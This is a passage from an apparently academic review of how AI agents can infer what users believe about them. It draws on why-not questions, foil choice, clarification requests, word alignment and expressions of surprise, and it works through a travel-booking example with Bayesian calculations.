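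$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_p \frac{C_p}{|F' \cap \mathcal{R}(p)|}$$

where $C_p$ is the number of changes the user would have to make to their model to take in the fact $p$, $F'$ is the set of foils not yet answered, and $\mathcal{R}(p)$ is the set of foils that $p$ defeats. It picks the fact that costs least per foil and repeats until no foil is left.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains. They created the simpler models by randomly dropping half of each domain's predicates (the types of fact it uses). For a single foil in the rover domain, the average explanation involved about 3.6 changes, whereas supplying everything that might be missing would have taken about 169. With four foils, the algorithm took 49 seconds, compared with 204 for an exhaustive search, and its explanations were about 5% longer. No users took part, so the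 tests don't show whether people's beliefs match any model in the lattice.

The method assumes that a user's model is incomplete but contains no errors, which rules out some of the models in the travel example. "No access needed" and "same as the agent's" fit the assumption. "Has access" doesn't fit because it contains a false fact, and "travel time counts" doesn't fit because its costs are different. An agent using this method would conclude that the user had never heard of the access requirement, although "has access" was twice as likely in the table above. Sreedharan and colleagues leave incorrect models to future work.

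Their demonstration with a real robot shows that a foil's level of detail is also informative. While putting away groceries, the robot asked a person to put the sugar jar on a high shelf. A novice would just ask why the robot didn't do this itself, and the answer is that it can't reach. An expert would suggest a particular grip, and the answer is that the robot's hand would hit the table with that grip. Similarly, a traveller who asks "Why not the negotiated fare in the travel portal?" has heard of the portal and probably knows that it needs a login, so "no access needed" becomes less likely.

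### Reading the question with a language model

People don't phrase their questions as constraints, so something has to translate them. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, a study in which 131 people planned a family's afternoon with more activities than would fit. About half of them could ask questions in their own words. In a sample of 100 questions, the models translated 91 correctly, and most of the errors were questions sent to the wrong part of the system.

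Users of that version picked 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from on-screen suggestions, which Fouilhé and colleagues had added because people in a pilot study struggled to come up with questions. A foil picked from a list is weaker evidence about a user's beliefs than one the user thought of, since the user may have clicked on it just because it was there. An agent that offers suggestions should record which questions came from them.

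The translation can also lose evidence about what the user expected. The system uses the same information to answer "Why isn't this activity in the plan?", "What if I insist on it?" and "Can it be done?", which is reasonable if the goal is only to answer the question. But asking why the activity isn't in the plan suggests that the user expected it to fit, while a user who asks whether it can be done may or may not have expected that. To learn about the user, an agent needs the original wording as well as the formal version.

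Language models can also look for the mistaken belief directly. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm asks questions of the form "Why can't you...?". The system traces each question to one of four false beliefs about the robot:

- it knows a kind of object that it doesn't know;
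- it can see an object that it has not detected;
- it has learned an action that it has never learned;
- it can carry out a known action now, although a precondition is missing.

A fifth outcome is that the robot can do what the user asked about. A language model matches the words of the question against the robot's lists of objects and actions, and stops at the first mismatch. The system doesn't need a separate model of the user.

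In tests on a digital copy of the robot, using 40 episodes run three times each, the system was right about undetected objects every time and about missing preconditions 78.8% of the time. Some failures came from odd labels, such as a kitchen cabinet that the robot's database listed under its IKEA product name and the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4%. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers against expected ones. This grading tested whether the system had found the right obstacle in the robot's model, but not whether a real user held the matching belief.

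In the travel agent example, the system would report the same missing precondition, account access, whether the user thinks no access is needed or thinks the agent already has it. The user's reply can show which they believed. When the robot of Besch and colleagues explains that it can't open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, the user can object that the drawer is closed. The objection shows that the user knew the precondition and thought it was met. "But IT gave you access last week" would be the same kind of evidence.

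The user's belief might also be true. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that either side starts with the correct model. Its design uses a language model to determine from the human's words whether the human or the robot is missing a fact, and which fact it is. The robot then either updates its own model or explains the fact to the human and asks them to repeat the explanation. The paper proposes an experiment about preparing a dinner party but reports no results. The travel agent, likewise, should try the login before concluding that the user is wrong.

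### Foils without false beliefs, and false beliefs without foils

Like the user who didn't think of the distant airport, someone with an accurate model of the agent can reason badly from it, and so propose an unworkable plan. Krarup and colleagues represent this by treating a person's plan as the product of two things, a planning model $\Pi^H$ and a planning capability $\mathbb{C}^H$, which turns models into plans. The human and the agent disagree when

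$$\mathbb{C}^H(\Pi^H) \neq \mathbb{C}^P(\Pi^P)$$

where $P$ stands for the agent's planner. This can happen even if $\Pi^H$ and $\Pi^P$ are identical. Krarup and colleagues assume that the people in their study already knew the planning model. Their 168 questions therefore show which foils people name, but can't show how often a foil comes from a false belief about the agent.

This affects the estimate a great deal. In the travel example, a user who knew that the agent had no access had only a 2% chance of asking about the company rate anyway. If that chance is 10%, the probability that the user's model is correct rises from 0.16 to 0.46, above the 0.31 for "has access". An agent needs some idea of how often its users overlook things before it can treat a foil as a sign of a false belief.

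Some users ask "why not" out of curiosity about the alternatives. Krarup and colleagues describe how questions changed when engineers introduced automated planning for drilling. At first the engineers mostly asked how the system worked in general. Once they understood and trusted it, they were more likely to ask about alternatives and the purpose of particular actions. The same "why not" question may therefore be better evidence of a false belief when it comes from a newcomer.

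A foil also reveals more when it specifies more of the plan. The most common type of question in their study (75 of 168) asks why an action is in the plan at all, so its foil is any plan without that action. "Why change planes in Madrid?" is compatible with a direct flight, a change in Paris or a train. Nearly every model of the travel agent allows some acceptable plan that avoids Madrid, so the likelihood ratio between most pairs of models will be close to 1.

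A user who raises no objection may still be wrong about the agent. Ho and Tran designed a dialogue in which a robot doesn't know the human's model and learns about it from the plans the human proposes. In their example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to put B on A. The human suggests stacking B on A, and the robot replies that it must be holding B first. The human then suggests picking up B and stacking it, and the robot replies that nothing may be on top of B. The human then agrees with the robot's four-step plan.

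The human's model is still wrong because it lets the robot lift one block off another even when the first isn't on the second. This error doesn't change the best plan for two blocks, so the robot can't detect it, even though Ho and Tran simulate the human with a program and assume truthful parties and perfect communication. The error appears only in a task with a tower of three blocks, where the human proposes a plan that depends on it.

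## Which alternative does a bare "why?" have in mind?

An agent must know the foil to test it against candidate models, but people who ask why rarely name one. In a well-known but probably apocryphal story, someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he says it's because that's where the money is. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this exchange to show how an answer can miss the question. Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the questioner wants to know why he robs banks rather than not robbing them.

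The travel agent has the same problem when it proposes the \$280 flight with two stops and the user just asks, "Why this flight?" If the foil is the direct flight at the company rate, the user probably has a false belief about the agent's access. If it is another cheap flight with a shorter layover, the question isn't evidence of what the user believes about access.

### Why the answer depends on the foil

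In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the failure to build up food reserves may explain why the famine is in India rather than in other countries. On his account, explaining a contrast usually means citing a cause that was present in the actual case and has no counterpart in the foil. The money in banks can therefore explain why Sutton robs banks rather than other places, but not why he robs them when other people don't, since the money is there for them too.

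Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and shows that different psychological theories have assumed different contrasts. The first four rows below follow his list. The last two come from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller (2017) describes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things.

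| What the user compares the choice with | What "Why did you pick this flight?" would mean |
|---|---|
| Its not happening | Why did you pick a flight at all? |
| The normal case | Why not a direct flight, as usual? |
| Another choice | Why not the flight through Paris? |
| What should have happened | Why not one that company policy allows? |
| Another case | Why this, when you found my colleague a direct one? |
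| Another time | Why this, when you picked a direct one last month? |

In the last two rows, the foil is something that really happened, so it isn't an alternative plan for this trip. Krarup and colleagues' constraints don't obviously cover these questions.

The agent can't avoid choosing a foil by taking it to be "anything else". Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why this rather than not this?" would require listing every cause of the event. Some why-questions may also have no foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that these ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity. If they are right, an agent that looks for a foil behind every "why?" will sometimes attribute to its user an expectation the user never had.

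The wording of a question can narrow down which alternative the user has in mind. According to Hilton, people focus on whatever is abnormal about an event unless the wording directs them elsewhere. He describes a study by McGill in which people explained a roommate's choice of chemistry by talking about the roommate, and their own choice by talking about chemistry. This difference shrank greatly when the question was why "you in particular" chose it. Similarly, "Why this flight in particular?" suggests a comparison with other flights rather than with not booking. In speech, stress can also indicate the alternative, but an agent that reads typed messages can't hear it.

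### Three cues to the foil

When the wording doesn't show which alternative the user has in mind, the agent could look at what the user had expected. People often ask why because something surprised them, so the alternative may be the event they had predicted.

The agent could also look for the alternative most similar to what happened. Miller quotes Lipton's view that contrasting what happened (the fact) with an alternative (the foil) is sensible only if the two have largely similar histories, because otherwise nobody would know where to start answering. Miller infers that people could use this similarity to work out which foil a questioner means.

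Another possible cue is what could have happened instead, judged in hindsight. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) proposes that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, rather than with expectations they already had. (This is the psychologist Dale Miller, not the author of the survey.) If so, a user can be puzzled by an action without having predicted a different one.

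The cues can point to three different foils. Suppose the user expected a shortlist from the agent, but it proposes the two-stop flight. The foil is the shortlist if we go by prior expectation, and another two-stop flight at about the same price if we go by similarity. If we go by hindsight, it may be the direct flight, which the user hadn't thought about until they saw "11 hours".

### Which cue people follow

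Besch and Gerstenberg compared the three cues in an experiment with 200 people. They wrote three versions of each of five short scenarios, for 15 vignettes in total. In one scenario, Sally opens a window, and the versions differ in whether she wants cooler air or only her companion Frank does, whether air conditioning would work better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside.

One group of 51 people read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: why Sally instead of Frank, why open it instead of not opening it, or why open it instead of turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about 50 chose between the matching events (Frank opens the window, Sally doesn't open it, Sally turns on the air conditioning). One group chose the event that could happen next, another the event closest to what had happened, and the third the event that could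 have happened instead. All the groups knew that Sally had opened the window, except the one asked what could happen next.

With 15 vignettes and three options each, there were 45 percentages to compare between groups.

| Cue | Correlation with foil choices | Variance explained on its own | Coefficient in the combined regression | Prediction score against equal guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight expectation | .82 | 67% | 1.16 | +138.5 |
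| Closeness | .62 | 37% | 0.10 | +49.5 |
| Prior expectation | .58 | 33% | −0.37 | −104.4 |

The combined regression predicts the percentage of people choosing a foil from all three cues. If the share of people choosing an option in hindsight rises by 10 percentage points and the other two cues stay the same, the predicted share choosing it as the foil rises by about 12 points. Closeness has no clear additional effect, since its credible interval includes zero (−0.16 to 0.36). Together the three cues explain 72% of the variance, only a little more than hindsight alone.

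On its own, prior expectation is positively related to choosing a foil. Its coefficient is negative in the regression that also includes hindsight answers, but prior and hindsight answers correlate at .86, so the regression has few cases in which they differ. Besch and Gerstenberg warn that signs can flip when predictors overlap this much, so the negative coefficient doesn't mean that people avoid foils they would have predicted.

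Percentages for three options must add up to 100, which breaks an assumption of ordinary regression. As a check, they therefore fitted a multinomial model to the individual choices. For each cue, the model learned how often that cue's group chose each option and used those frequencies to predict the foil group's choices. The score in the last column is the total log probability the model assigned to the foil group's choices, minus the total from assigning each option a probability of one third. Hindsight and closeness predicted those choices better than equal guessing did, and prior expectation predicted them worse.

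The scores also show that a single question leaves a lot of uncertainty about which foil the person has in mind. Averaged over the foil group's 765 choices, the hindsight score means that the model gave the chosen option a probability of about 0.40 (a geometric mean), compared with 0.33 for equal guessing. The study's figure for predicting one half of the participants from the other is only slightly higher, at about 0.42 when converted in the same way. The high correlation describes what groups of people tend to choose. An agent that inferred foils as well as people do would still often be unsure what one user meant.

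Hindsight judgments may have done better than prior expectations partly because of the wording. The hindsight question and the foil options both contain the word "instead", and "what could have happened instead?" is about possibility as much as expectation. The prior-expectation group also wasn't given the event that actually followed as an option. These details could affect the size of the gap, but they probably don't account for all of it.

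### Language models on the same task

An agent built on a language model might ask the model which foil the user meant. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the vignettes and questions to four models and collected 50 one-letter answers per question from each. The table counts the vignettes in which a model's most common answer matched people's most common answer. Random guessing would produce a match in about five vignettes.

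| Model | Foil matches (of 15) | Hindsight matches (of 15) | Variance in the model's foil choices explained by its own hindsight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 12 | 11 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 10 | 11 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | 6 | 4 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 5 | 6 | 3% |

The two larger models often found the foil that most people chose, while the smaller models did about as well as chance. The larger models differed by only two vignettes, which is too small a difference to say which is better.

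The results in the last column are less encouraging. The corresponding figure for people is 67%, but in the multinomial check, none of the four models had stated expectations that predicted its own foil choices better than equal guessing. A model can pick a plausible foil and still give an unrelated answer when asked what could have happened instead, so an agent shouldn't use one answer to confirm the other.

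The models' answers are also poor estimates of how likely people are to choose each foil. Besch and Gerstenberg measured how well the spread of each model's 50 answers matched the spread of people's choices. Llama and GPT-5.2 came closest, but on the same scale as before they gave people's choices a probability of only about 0.19 and 0.17, which is worse than equal guessing. This is probably because a model often gives the same answer nearly every time, which leaves almost no probability for the foils that a minority of people chose. If a model names the same foil in all 50 samples, the agent should treat that as one fallible opinion.

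Newer models may do better, and these models might too if they could reason before answering. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that, for now, people may have to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

### What a hindsight foil says about the user's beliefs

If foils come from hindsight, they are imperfect evidence of what the user believed before the agent acted. A user who asks why the agent didn't choose the direct flight may never have expected it to, and may have had no view about flights until they saw the proposal. An agent that had predicted "the user expects a cheap flight with stops" shouldn't conclude from the question that its prediction was wrong.

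The foil is better evidence of what the user believes now than of what they believed before. Someone who has the company-rate flight in mind probably thinks, when they ask, that the agent could have booked it, whether they already thought so a minute ago or only when they saw the price. This is the belief that matters for the explanation. The strong correlation between prior and hindsight answers suggests that the two foils will often be the same, so the question is still some evidence of the earlier belief.

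The experiment can't show how much less, because it had no real questioners. The participants judged what an imaginary person meant, so a popular foil is one that third parties agreed on, and nobody knows whether a real questioner would have meant it. The participants also had to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew about the scenario. An agent can't assume this about its user, because it is trying to estimate how the user's knowledge differs from its own. When it considers what could have happened instead, it has to include things that only the user thinks were possible.

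The events also all concerned people. Most readers have a good idea of what Sally and Frank can do about a warm room, but users are often much less sure what an AI agent can do, so their foils may be more varied and harder to guess.

### Keeping several foils open, or asking

The agent doesn't have to commit itself to one foil. Let $q$ be the question as the user worded it, $f$ a possible foil and $m$ a candidate mental model. Then

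$$P(m \mid q) \propto P(m)\sum_f P(f \mid m)\,P(q \mid f, m)$$

$P(f \mid m)$ is the probability that a user with model $m$ has the foil $f$ in mind after seeing what the agent did, so it includes any effect of hindsight. $P(q \mid f, m)$ is the probability that they would then ask in those words, so it depends on phrases like "in particular".

The agent could use a language model to list foils. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) prompts one to list the actions that two people "were realistically choosing between" and that an observer would compare with what they did. The travel agent would have to ask the model for the options as the user might see them, because a list of what the agent could really have done would leave out the company rate.

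Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.30 to the user believing that the agent can book at the company rate, as in the previous example, where two of the four models implied that belief. The other numbers are again made up.

| Foil | Probability if the user thinks it can | Probability if the user thinks it can't | Overall probability of the foil | Probability of "thinks it can" if this is the foil |
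|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight at the company rate | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Direct flight at the public fare | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Another flight with two stops | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

If users who think the agent can book at the company rate are as likely to ask "Why this flight?" as users who don't, the question leaves the estimate at 0.30. An agent that picked the most probable foil and treated it as certain would lower the estimate to 0.15, although that foil has a 59% chance of being wrong. The bare question is informative only if one belief makes people more likely to ask it. If users who think the agent can book at the company rate are twice as likely to ask, because the proposal surprises them more, the estimate rises to 0.46 before the agent knows anything about the foil.

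The agent also has to choose an answer. *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) models an explainer who considers the questioner's current mental model and changes it in whatever way will help the questioner most. An agent with several foils in mind could likewise choose the answer that helps most on average. "It's the cheapest fare I can see, and I can't open your company account" would address all three foils in the table. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may favour foils they can explain well. An agent with plenty of fare data could easily come to treat every "why?" as a question about price.

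Asking "Instead of what?" makes sense when the foils need different answers, or when they imply very different beliefs and the agent is about to rely on one of them. An open question is better than a menu because a foil picked from a list is weaker evidence. But the user still answers an open question in hindsight, so if the agent needs to know what they expected before it acted, it should look at what they wrote before the proposal appeared, such as "tell me what the company rate comes to".

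## What do requests for clarification reveal?

Users also ask what an agent said, meant, did or can do. To interpret questions like "Which account?", "Is that booked now?" and "Can you see my calendar?", the agent has to consider what a user would have to believe, or be unsure of, to ask them. It can't look for models in which the user's alternative plan would work, because these questions don't propose one. Often the user's belief or uncertainty has nothing to do with the agent. Someone who asks what a layover is needs a definition, and would be about equally likely to ask regardless of what they thought the agent could do.

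### Hearing, understanding and purpose

People in conversation keep checking that they have understood each other. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, follow the psychologist Herbert Clark in calling this grounding. They distinguish clarification, which deals with uncertainty about what someone meant ("What did you mean by that?"), from repair, which corrects a misunderstanding that has already happened ("I meant Tuesday, not Thursday").

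Suppose the travel agent writes, "I need access to the company account before I can hold this fare." The user's reply shows where the message failed.

| The user's reply | What went wrong | What it suggests about their beliefs about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, your message got cut off" | They didn't receive all of it | Almost nothing |
| "What does 'hold' mean?" | They don't know the word | Almost nothing |
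| "Which company account?" | They don't know what the agent is referring to | They may not have known that it needs an account |
| "What do you need access for?" | They understood the sentence but not its purpose | They may think it can get the company rate without logging in |
| "Hold it? Aren't you just comparing prices?" | The agent is doing something they didn't expect | They thought its task was only to search |

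The last three replies are evidence of what the user believes about the agent, but each has other explanations. A user whose employer has two accounts will ask "Which company account?" regardless of what they believe about the agent's access. Someone who asks why the agent needs access may already know that a login is required and be worried about handing over a password.

Like "why not" questions, requests for clarification are more informative when they are detailed. Almost anyone could ask "What?", but "Do you mean the travel portal?" includes the user's best guess at what the agent meant.

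Most requests for clarification are probably about the task. *It's our fault!* (Weitz, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2021) collected 117 text conversations in which a person and an agent had to solve puzzles on a spaceship's control panel. The person could see the panel but had no instructions, and the agent had the instructions but couldn't see the panel. In one conversation, the agent mentions the colour of a slider and the user asks what the slider is, then reports the colour once the agent has described it. The question shows that the user didn't recognise part of the panel, but it reveals little about what they thought of the agent, except that they expected it could explain.

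In a survey after the game, another participant said they thought the agent had deliberately sent them in the wrong direction until it was too late to recover. In fact, the researchers had programmed it to make an incorrect assumption in three of the four puzzles so that everyone would experience some mistakes. Users who think an agent is misleading them have little reason to ask it what it means, so an agent that relies on clarification requests could miss some of their most serious misconceptions about its intentions.

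### Asking about an ability or taking it for granted

Asking "Can you see my calendar?" shows that the user is unsure whether the assistant can see it, while a user who asks "What's on my calendar on Tuesday?" seems to take that ability for granted. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this difference when they counted prompts in which users assumed an assistant could browse the web or run code.

Making a sentence negative usually leaves its presuppositions unchanged. "Don't use the company account this time" presupposes that the agent could use the account, just as "Use the company account" does. Users who give these opposite instructions probably hold the same belief about what the agent can do.

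The agent needs a third candidate, "unsure", besides "thinks it can" and "thinks it can't" to represent a direct question properly, because a user can also be undecided. Suppose the agent initially assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "can", 0.30 to "unsure" and 0.30 to "can't". The likelihoods in the table are made up.

| The user's message | Likelihood if the user thinks it can / is unsure / thinks it can't | New probability of can / unsure / can't |
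|---|---|---|
| "Are you able to open the company account?" | 0.05 / 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.72 / 0.12 |
| "What does the company account show for Tuesday?" | 0.30 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.11 / 0.02 |
| "Can you check the company account for Tuesday?" | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.55 / 0.41 / 0.04 |

The last message is harder to interpret because, in English, "Can you...?" can be a question about ability or a polite request, as in "Can you pass the salt?" Details such as a date make a request more likely, but they don't rule out doubt about whether the agent can do it. The agent can therefore be fairly confident that this user doesn't think access is impossible, but it can't tell whether they take access for granted.

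A request's presuppositions can also mislead about what the user believes. Shaikh and colleagues collect requests that a language model shouldn't answer without checking something first, including one for a prediction for a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. Some of these requests need abilities that the models lacked, such as access to current information. The user may have assumed that the model knew the teams' recent results, or may have been happy with a guess based on old ones.

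The agent's answer is likely to change what the user believes. If the agent says that it can't open the account, most users will no longer be unsure whether it can. The question is then evidence of what the user believed before the answer, so the agent should update its estimate again to account for its own reply.

### How often users ask, and what they do instead

Shaikh and colleagues measured how often people clarify in two collections of conversations with language models, WildChat and Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label each turn.

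| | Conversations with language models | Conversations with a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that repair or reformulate | 23% | 7% |

The 6% is only a rough guide to how often users ask about something unclear. Shaikh and colleagues count a turn as a clarification if the user asks what the assistant meant or clears up a possible misunderstanding without asking anything. A question such as "Can you see my calendar?" may well fall into another category, because it doesn't refer to anything the assistant has said. The labels are also imperfect. On a test set with only seven clarifications, the model's F1 score for that category, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67 out of 1. Many of the human annotators' early disagreements were about whether a question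 was a clarification or a follow-up.

Still, the table suggests that users who run into trouble with a language model are more likely to correct it or rephrase their request than to ask what is going on. Some start again in a new session. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began with a repaired or reworded version of an instruction the user had given within the previous half hour. An agent that treats every session as new would mistake that instruction for an ordinary first request, although the user has just learned something discouraging about the agent.

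Repairs and reformulations also tend to cluster. In WildChat, they made up 12% of first turns, but the chance of one rose to 30% when the previous turn was also a repair or reformulation. These figures don't cover clarification requests, and they come from conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so the rates for current agents may be quite different.

Users in the puzzle game also preferred to rephrase. Misunderstandings took up 19% of the turns, and each lasted 7.5 turns on average. Weitz and colleagues found that rephrasing was the users' most successful way to resolve them. About 20% of the misunderstandings were never resolved, and in another 25% the users gave up on the point and continued the game. All 117 participants lost; 28% blamed only themselves and 13% blamed only the agent. People who think they have phrased something badly may try new words without asking whether the agent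 can do what they want.

Not asking a question is therefore weak evidence that the user's beliefs are correct. Suppose 20% of users with a false belief about the agent ask a clarifying question, compared with 5% of users whose beliefs are correct. If the agent starts from even odds and the user doesn't ask, the probability of a false belief falls only from 0.50 to 0.46.

### What students' questions showed about Jill Watson

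Clarification requests are uncommon, so an agent would have more evidence of what users think of it if the wording of their ordinary questions also reflected their views. Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, looked for such a link in an online master's course at Georgia Tech. For ten weeks, a program called Jill Watson answered questions about assignments and deadlines on the class forum. Every two weeks, students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable it was.

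The researchers paired each student's rating with the questions the student had posted to Jill Watson since the previous survey, giving 551 pairs. They fitted a linear regression for each of the three ratings, controlling for the week and for how much the student usually wrote. A positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with a more favourable rating.

| Feature | Humanlike | Intelligent | Likeable |
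|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different words per post | −3.34 | −3.37 | −3.91 |
| Length of words | −1.33 | −1.82 | −2.00 |
| Readability index | 2.33 | 2.41 | 3.00 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Variety among a student's posts | 0.17 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Similarity between question and answer | 1.02 | 1.53 | 2.55 |

The features have different units, so a larger coefficient in one row than in another doesn't mean a stronger effect.

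Students who used more words and longer words gave Jill Watson lower ratings. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people tend to speak more elaborately to someone they consider intelligent. They suggest that long, complicated questions led the program to answer poorly, which lowered the ratings. If so, the length of a question would add little information for an agent that has already detected its own poor answer.

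Other rows are also hard to use. The similarity between question and answer depends partly on whether Jill Watson gave a relevant reply, not only on the student's wording. The readability index estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, so harder texts score higher. Wang and colleagues take the positive coefficients to mean that easier questions go with better ratings. Unless they reversed the index, positive coefficients mean that harder questions go with better ratings.

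The models' adjusted R², the share of variation that they explain, was between 0.85 and 0.95. This seems far too high for survey ratings predicted from a few forum posts. It may be this high because the regressions had no constant term, in which case software often measures variation from zero instead of from the average rating. The published equation doesn't show a constant, but papers often leave it out even when the model has one. These figures also describe how well the models fit the data used to build them, not how well they would predict what a new student thinks.

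Even a good prediction of these ratings wouldn't show what a student believes the agent can do. A student who considers Jill Watson intelligent may or may not think it can see their grades. Some questions were also jokes or tests. Students asked about the meaning of life, perhaps to amuse classmates who could read the forum, and probably didn't expect a serious answer. One student asked, "How were you programmed?", and Jill Watson replied that it didn't understand the question. That question shows real curiosity about the agent, or at least a wish to test it.

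### Repeating the agent's words

People often adopt the words of the person they are talking to, which psychologists call alignment. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) ran five experiments to test whether alignment depends on what people believe about their partner. Participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and choosing the picture that matched a name. They believed the partner was either a person or a computer, but the experimenters had scripted all its responses. Participants repeated the partner's words more often if they thought it was a computer, and more often if they thought the computer was basic than if they thought it was advanced.

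A user's word choice may signal what they believe about the agent. If a user has been writing "company rate" and switches to "negotiated fare" after the agent uses that term, they may think the agent understands only its own vocabulary.

In *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (2010), Branigan, Pickering and colleagues describe three reasons a speaker may repeat a word. Speakers may expect the listener to understand it, they may want to be polite, or they may simply have just heard it. The last, called priming, doesn't depend on any belief about the listener. When researchers phoned Dutch shopkeepers and asked "At what time does your shop close?", the shopkeepers tended to answer "At five o'clock". When the question was "What time does your shop close?", they tended to leave out the "at". Presumably they weren't matching the question to avoid being misunderstood.

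Later results make priming look more important. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* reports on spoken tasks with two computer voices, one of which people had rated as less competent, more basic and less flexible. Participants copied the words and grammar of both voices equally, and copied computers no more than they copied people. In *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, Stoyanchev and Stent (2009) found that users of the Let's Go! telephone system adopted its way of stating times, which could be priming or an attempt to be understood.

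A single repeated word should therefore hardly change the estimate. The agent has better evidence if the user first tries their own term, gets a confused answer and then switches to the agent's term. Even that is evidence about which words the user thinks the agent understands, with little bearing on whether they think the agent can open the account.

### Habits from other products

Users also bring ways of writing from search engines, other chatbots and conversations with people. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) asked 63 people how they would phrase a question to a chatbot, then gave them questions about business travel to resolve using one. Some said they would write as they would to a real person, while others said they would use key terms or treat it like a search engine. One planned to be more specific and direct than with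 a human.

A message like "company rate Lisbon Tuesday" may come from someone who thinks the agent only matches keywords, or from someone who types that way out of habit. If the user switches to full sentences when they have more to explain, it was probably habit.

The agent's design also changes how people write. Vanderlyn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. People wrote an average of 10.2 words per message to a chatbot that answered each question immediately, but only 5.4 to one that asked them a fixed series of questions. Much of this difference probably arose because a question such as "How long is your trip?" needs only a short answer. Opening messages were closer in length, at 10.2 and 8.2 words. An agent that treats short messages as a sign of low expectations should therefore compare messages written in similar situations.

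Users' expectations mattered for how the conversations went. For example, people who expected a chatbot to ask them several questions were less successful with the one that answered immediately. The researchers compared users with and without each of eight expectations on five measures for three chatbots, and 27 of the 120 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six, so some of the results are probably false positives. The study didn't try to infer expectations from what people wrote, but its public dataset contains both, so researchers could use it to test whether this can be done.

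A user's experience can also mislead an agent in the other direction, by making the user seem less capable than they are. In the puzzle game, people who had played more cooperative games were slightly more likely to be in conversations where the agent misunderstood them (a correlation of 0.19). Weitz and colleagues suggest that these players expected the agent to behave like a human teammate. An agent that saw only their failed messages might decide that they needed simpler instructions, when they actually lacked an accurate idea of the agent.

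## How reliable are expressions of surprise?

Users who don't ask about an agent's unexpected action may still look or sound surprised by it. How surprising an event is to someone depends on how probable they thought it was, and the standard measure is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$S(e \mid m) = -\log_2 P(e \mid m)$$

Here $e$ is the event, $m$ is the user's mental model of the agent, and the unit is the bit. An event the user was certain would happen has zero surprise, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose the travel agent asks for a card number. A user who thinks the agent can open the company account, which has a card on file, might have given this request a probability of 1/16, so the surprise is 4 bits. A user who thinks the agent has no access might have given it a probability of 1/2, so the surprise is 1 bit.

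The agent can't measure these bits. At best it can notice that the user seems surprised, which is more likely when the user thought the event was improbable. By Bayes' rule, apparent surprise therefore lowers the odds of every mental model that predicted the agent's behaviour, relative to those that didn't.

An expression of surprise doesn't help the agent choose among the models that failed to predict its behaviour. The user may have thought that the agent could open the account, that it had saved a card from the last trip, that its task was only to compare prices, or that it would ask for payment after finding a hotel. If the card request had a probability of 1/16 under all four beliefs, the surprise doesn't change the odds between them. An agent that knows only that the user is surprised has little idea what to explain. With a "why not" question, the user would at least name an alternative,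 but they may have thought of it only in hindsight, and $S$ depends on what they expected beforehand.

### Reactions show wants more readily than beliefs

People's reactions usually also show whether they are pleased, and this depends on what they wanted. An observer who sees a reaction $r$ to an outcome $o$ can consider each combination of a belief $b$ and a desire $d$:

$$P(b, d \mid r, o) \propto P(r \mid b, d, o)\,P(b, d)$$

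In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) asked participants to infer a character's mental state from her emotional reactions, varying whether she wanted, expected and caused an outcome. In all the experiments, participants could tell what she wanted. When she observed the outcome without causing it, their ability to tell what she had believed depended on whether they saw only her reaction to the actual outcome or also her reaction to the outcome she expected.

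The travel agent has the same difficulty. If a user looks unhappy on seeing a \$280 fare, they probably want to pay less, but they may have expected the company rate, or they may have known that the agent could only find public fares and dreaded the price. If they were cheerful while the agent searched and became unhappy when the price appeared, they more likely expected the company rate. In a chat, the user might show that earlier cheerfulness in a message such as "Great, our rate to Lisbon is usually low".

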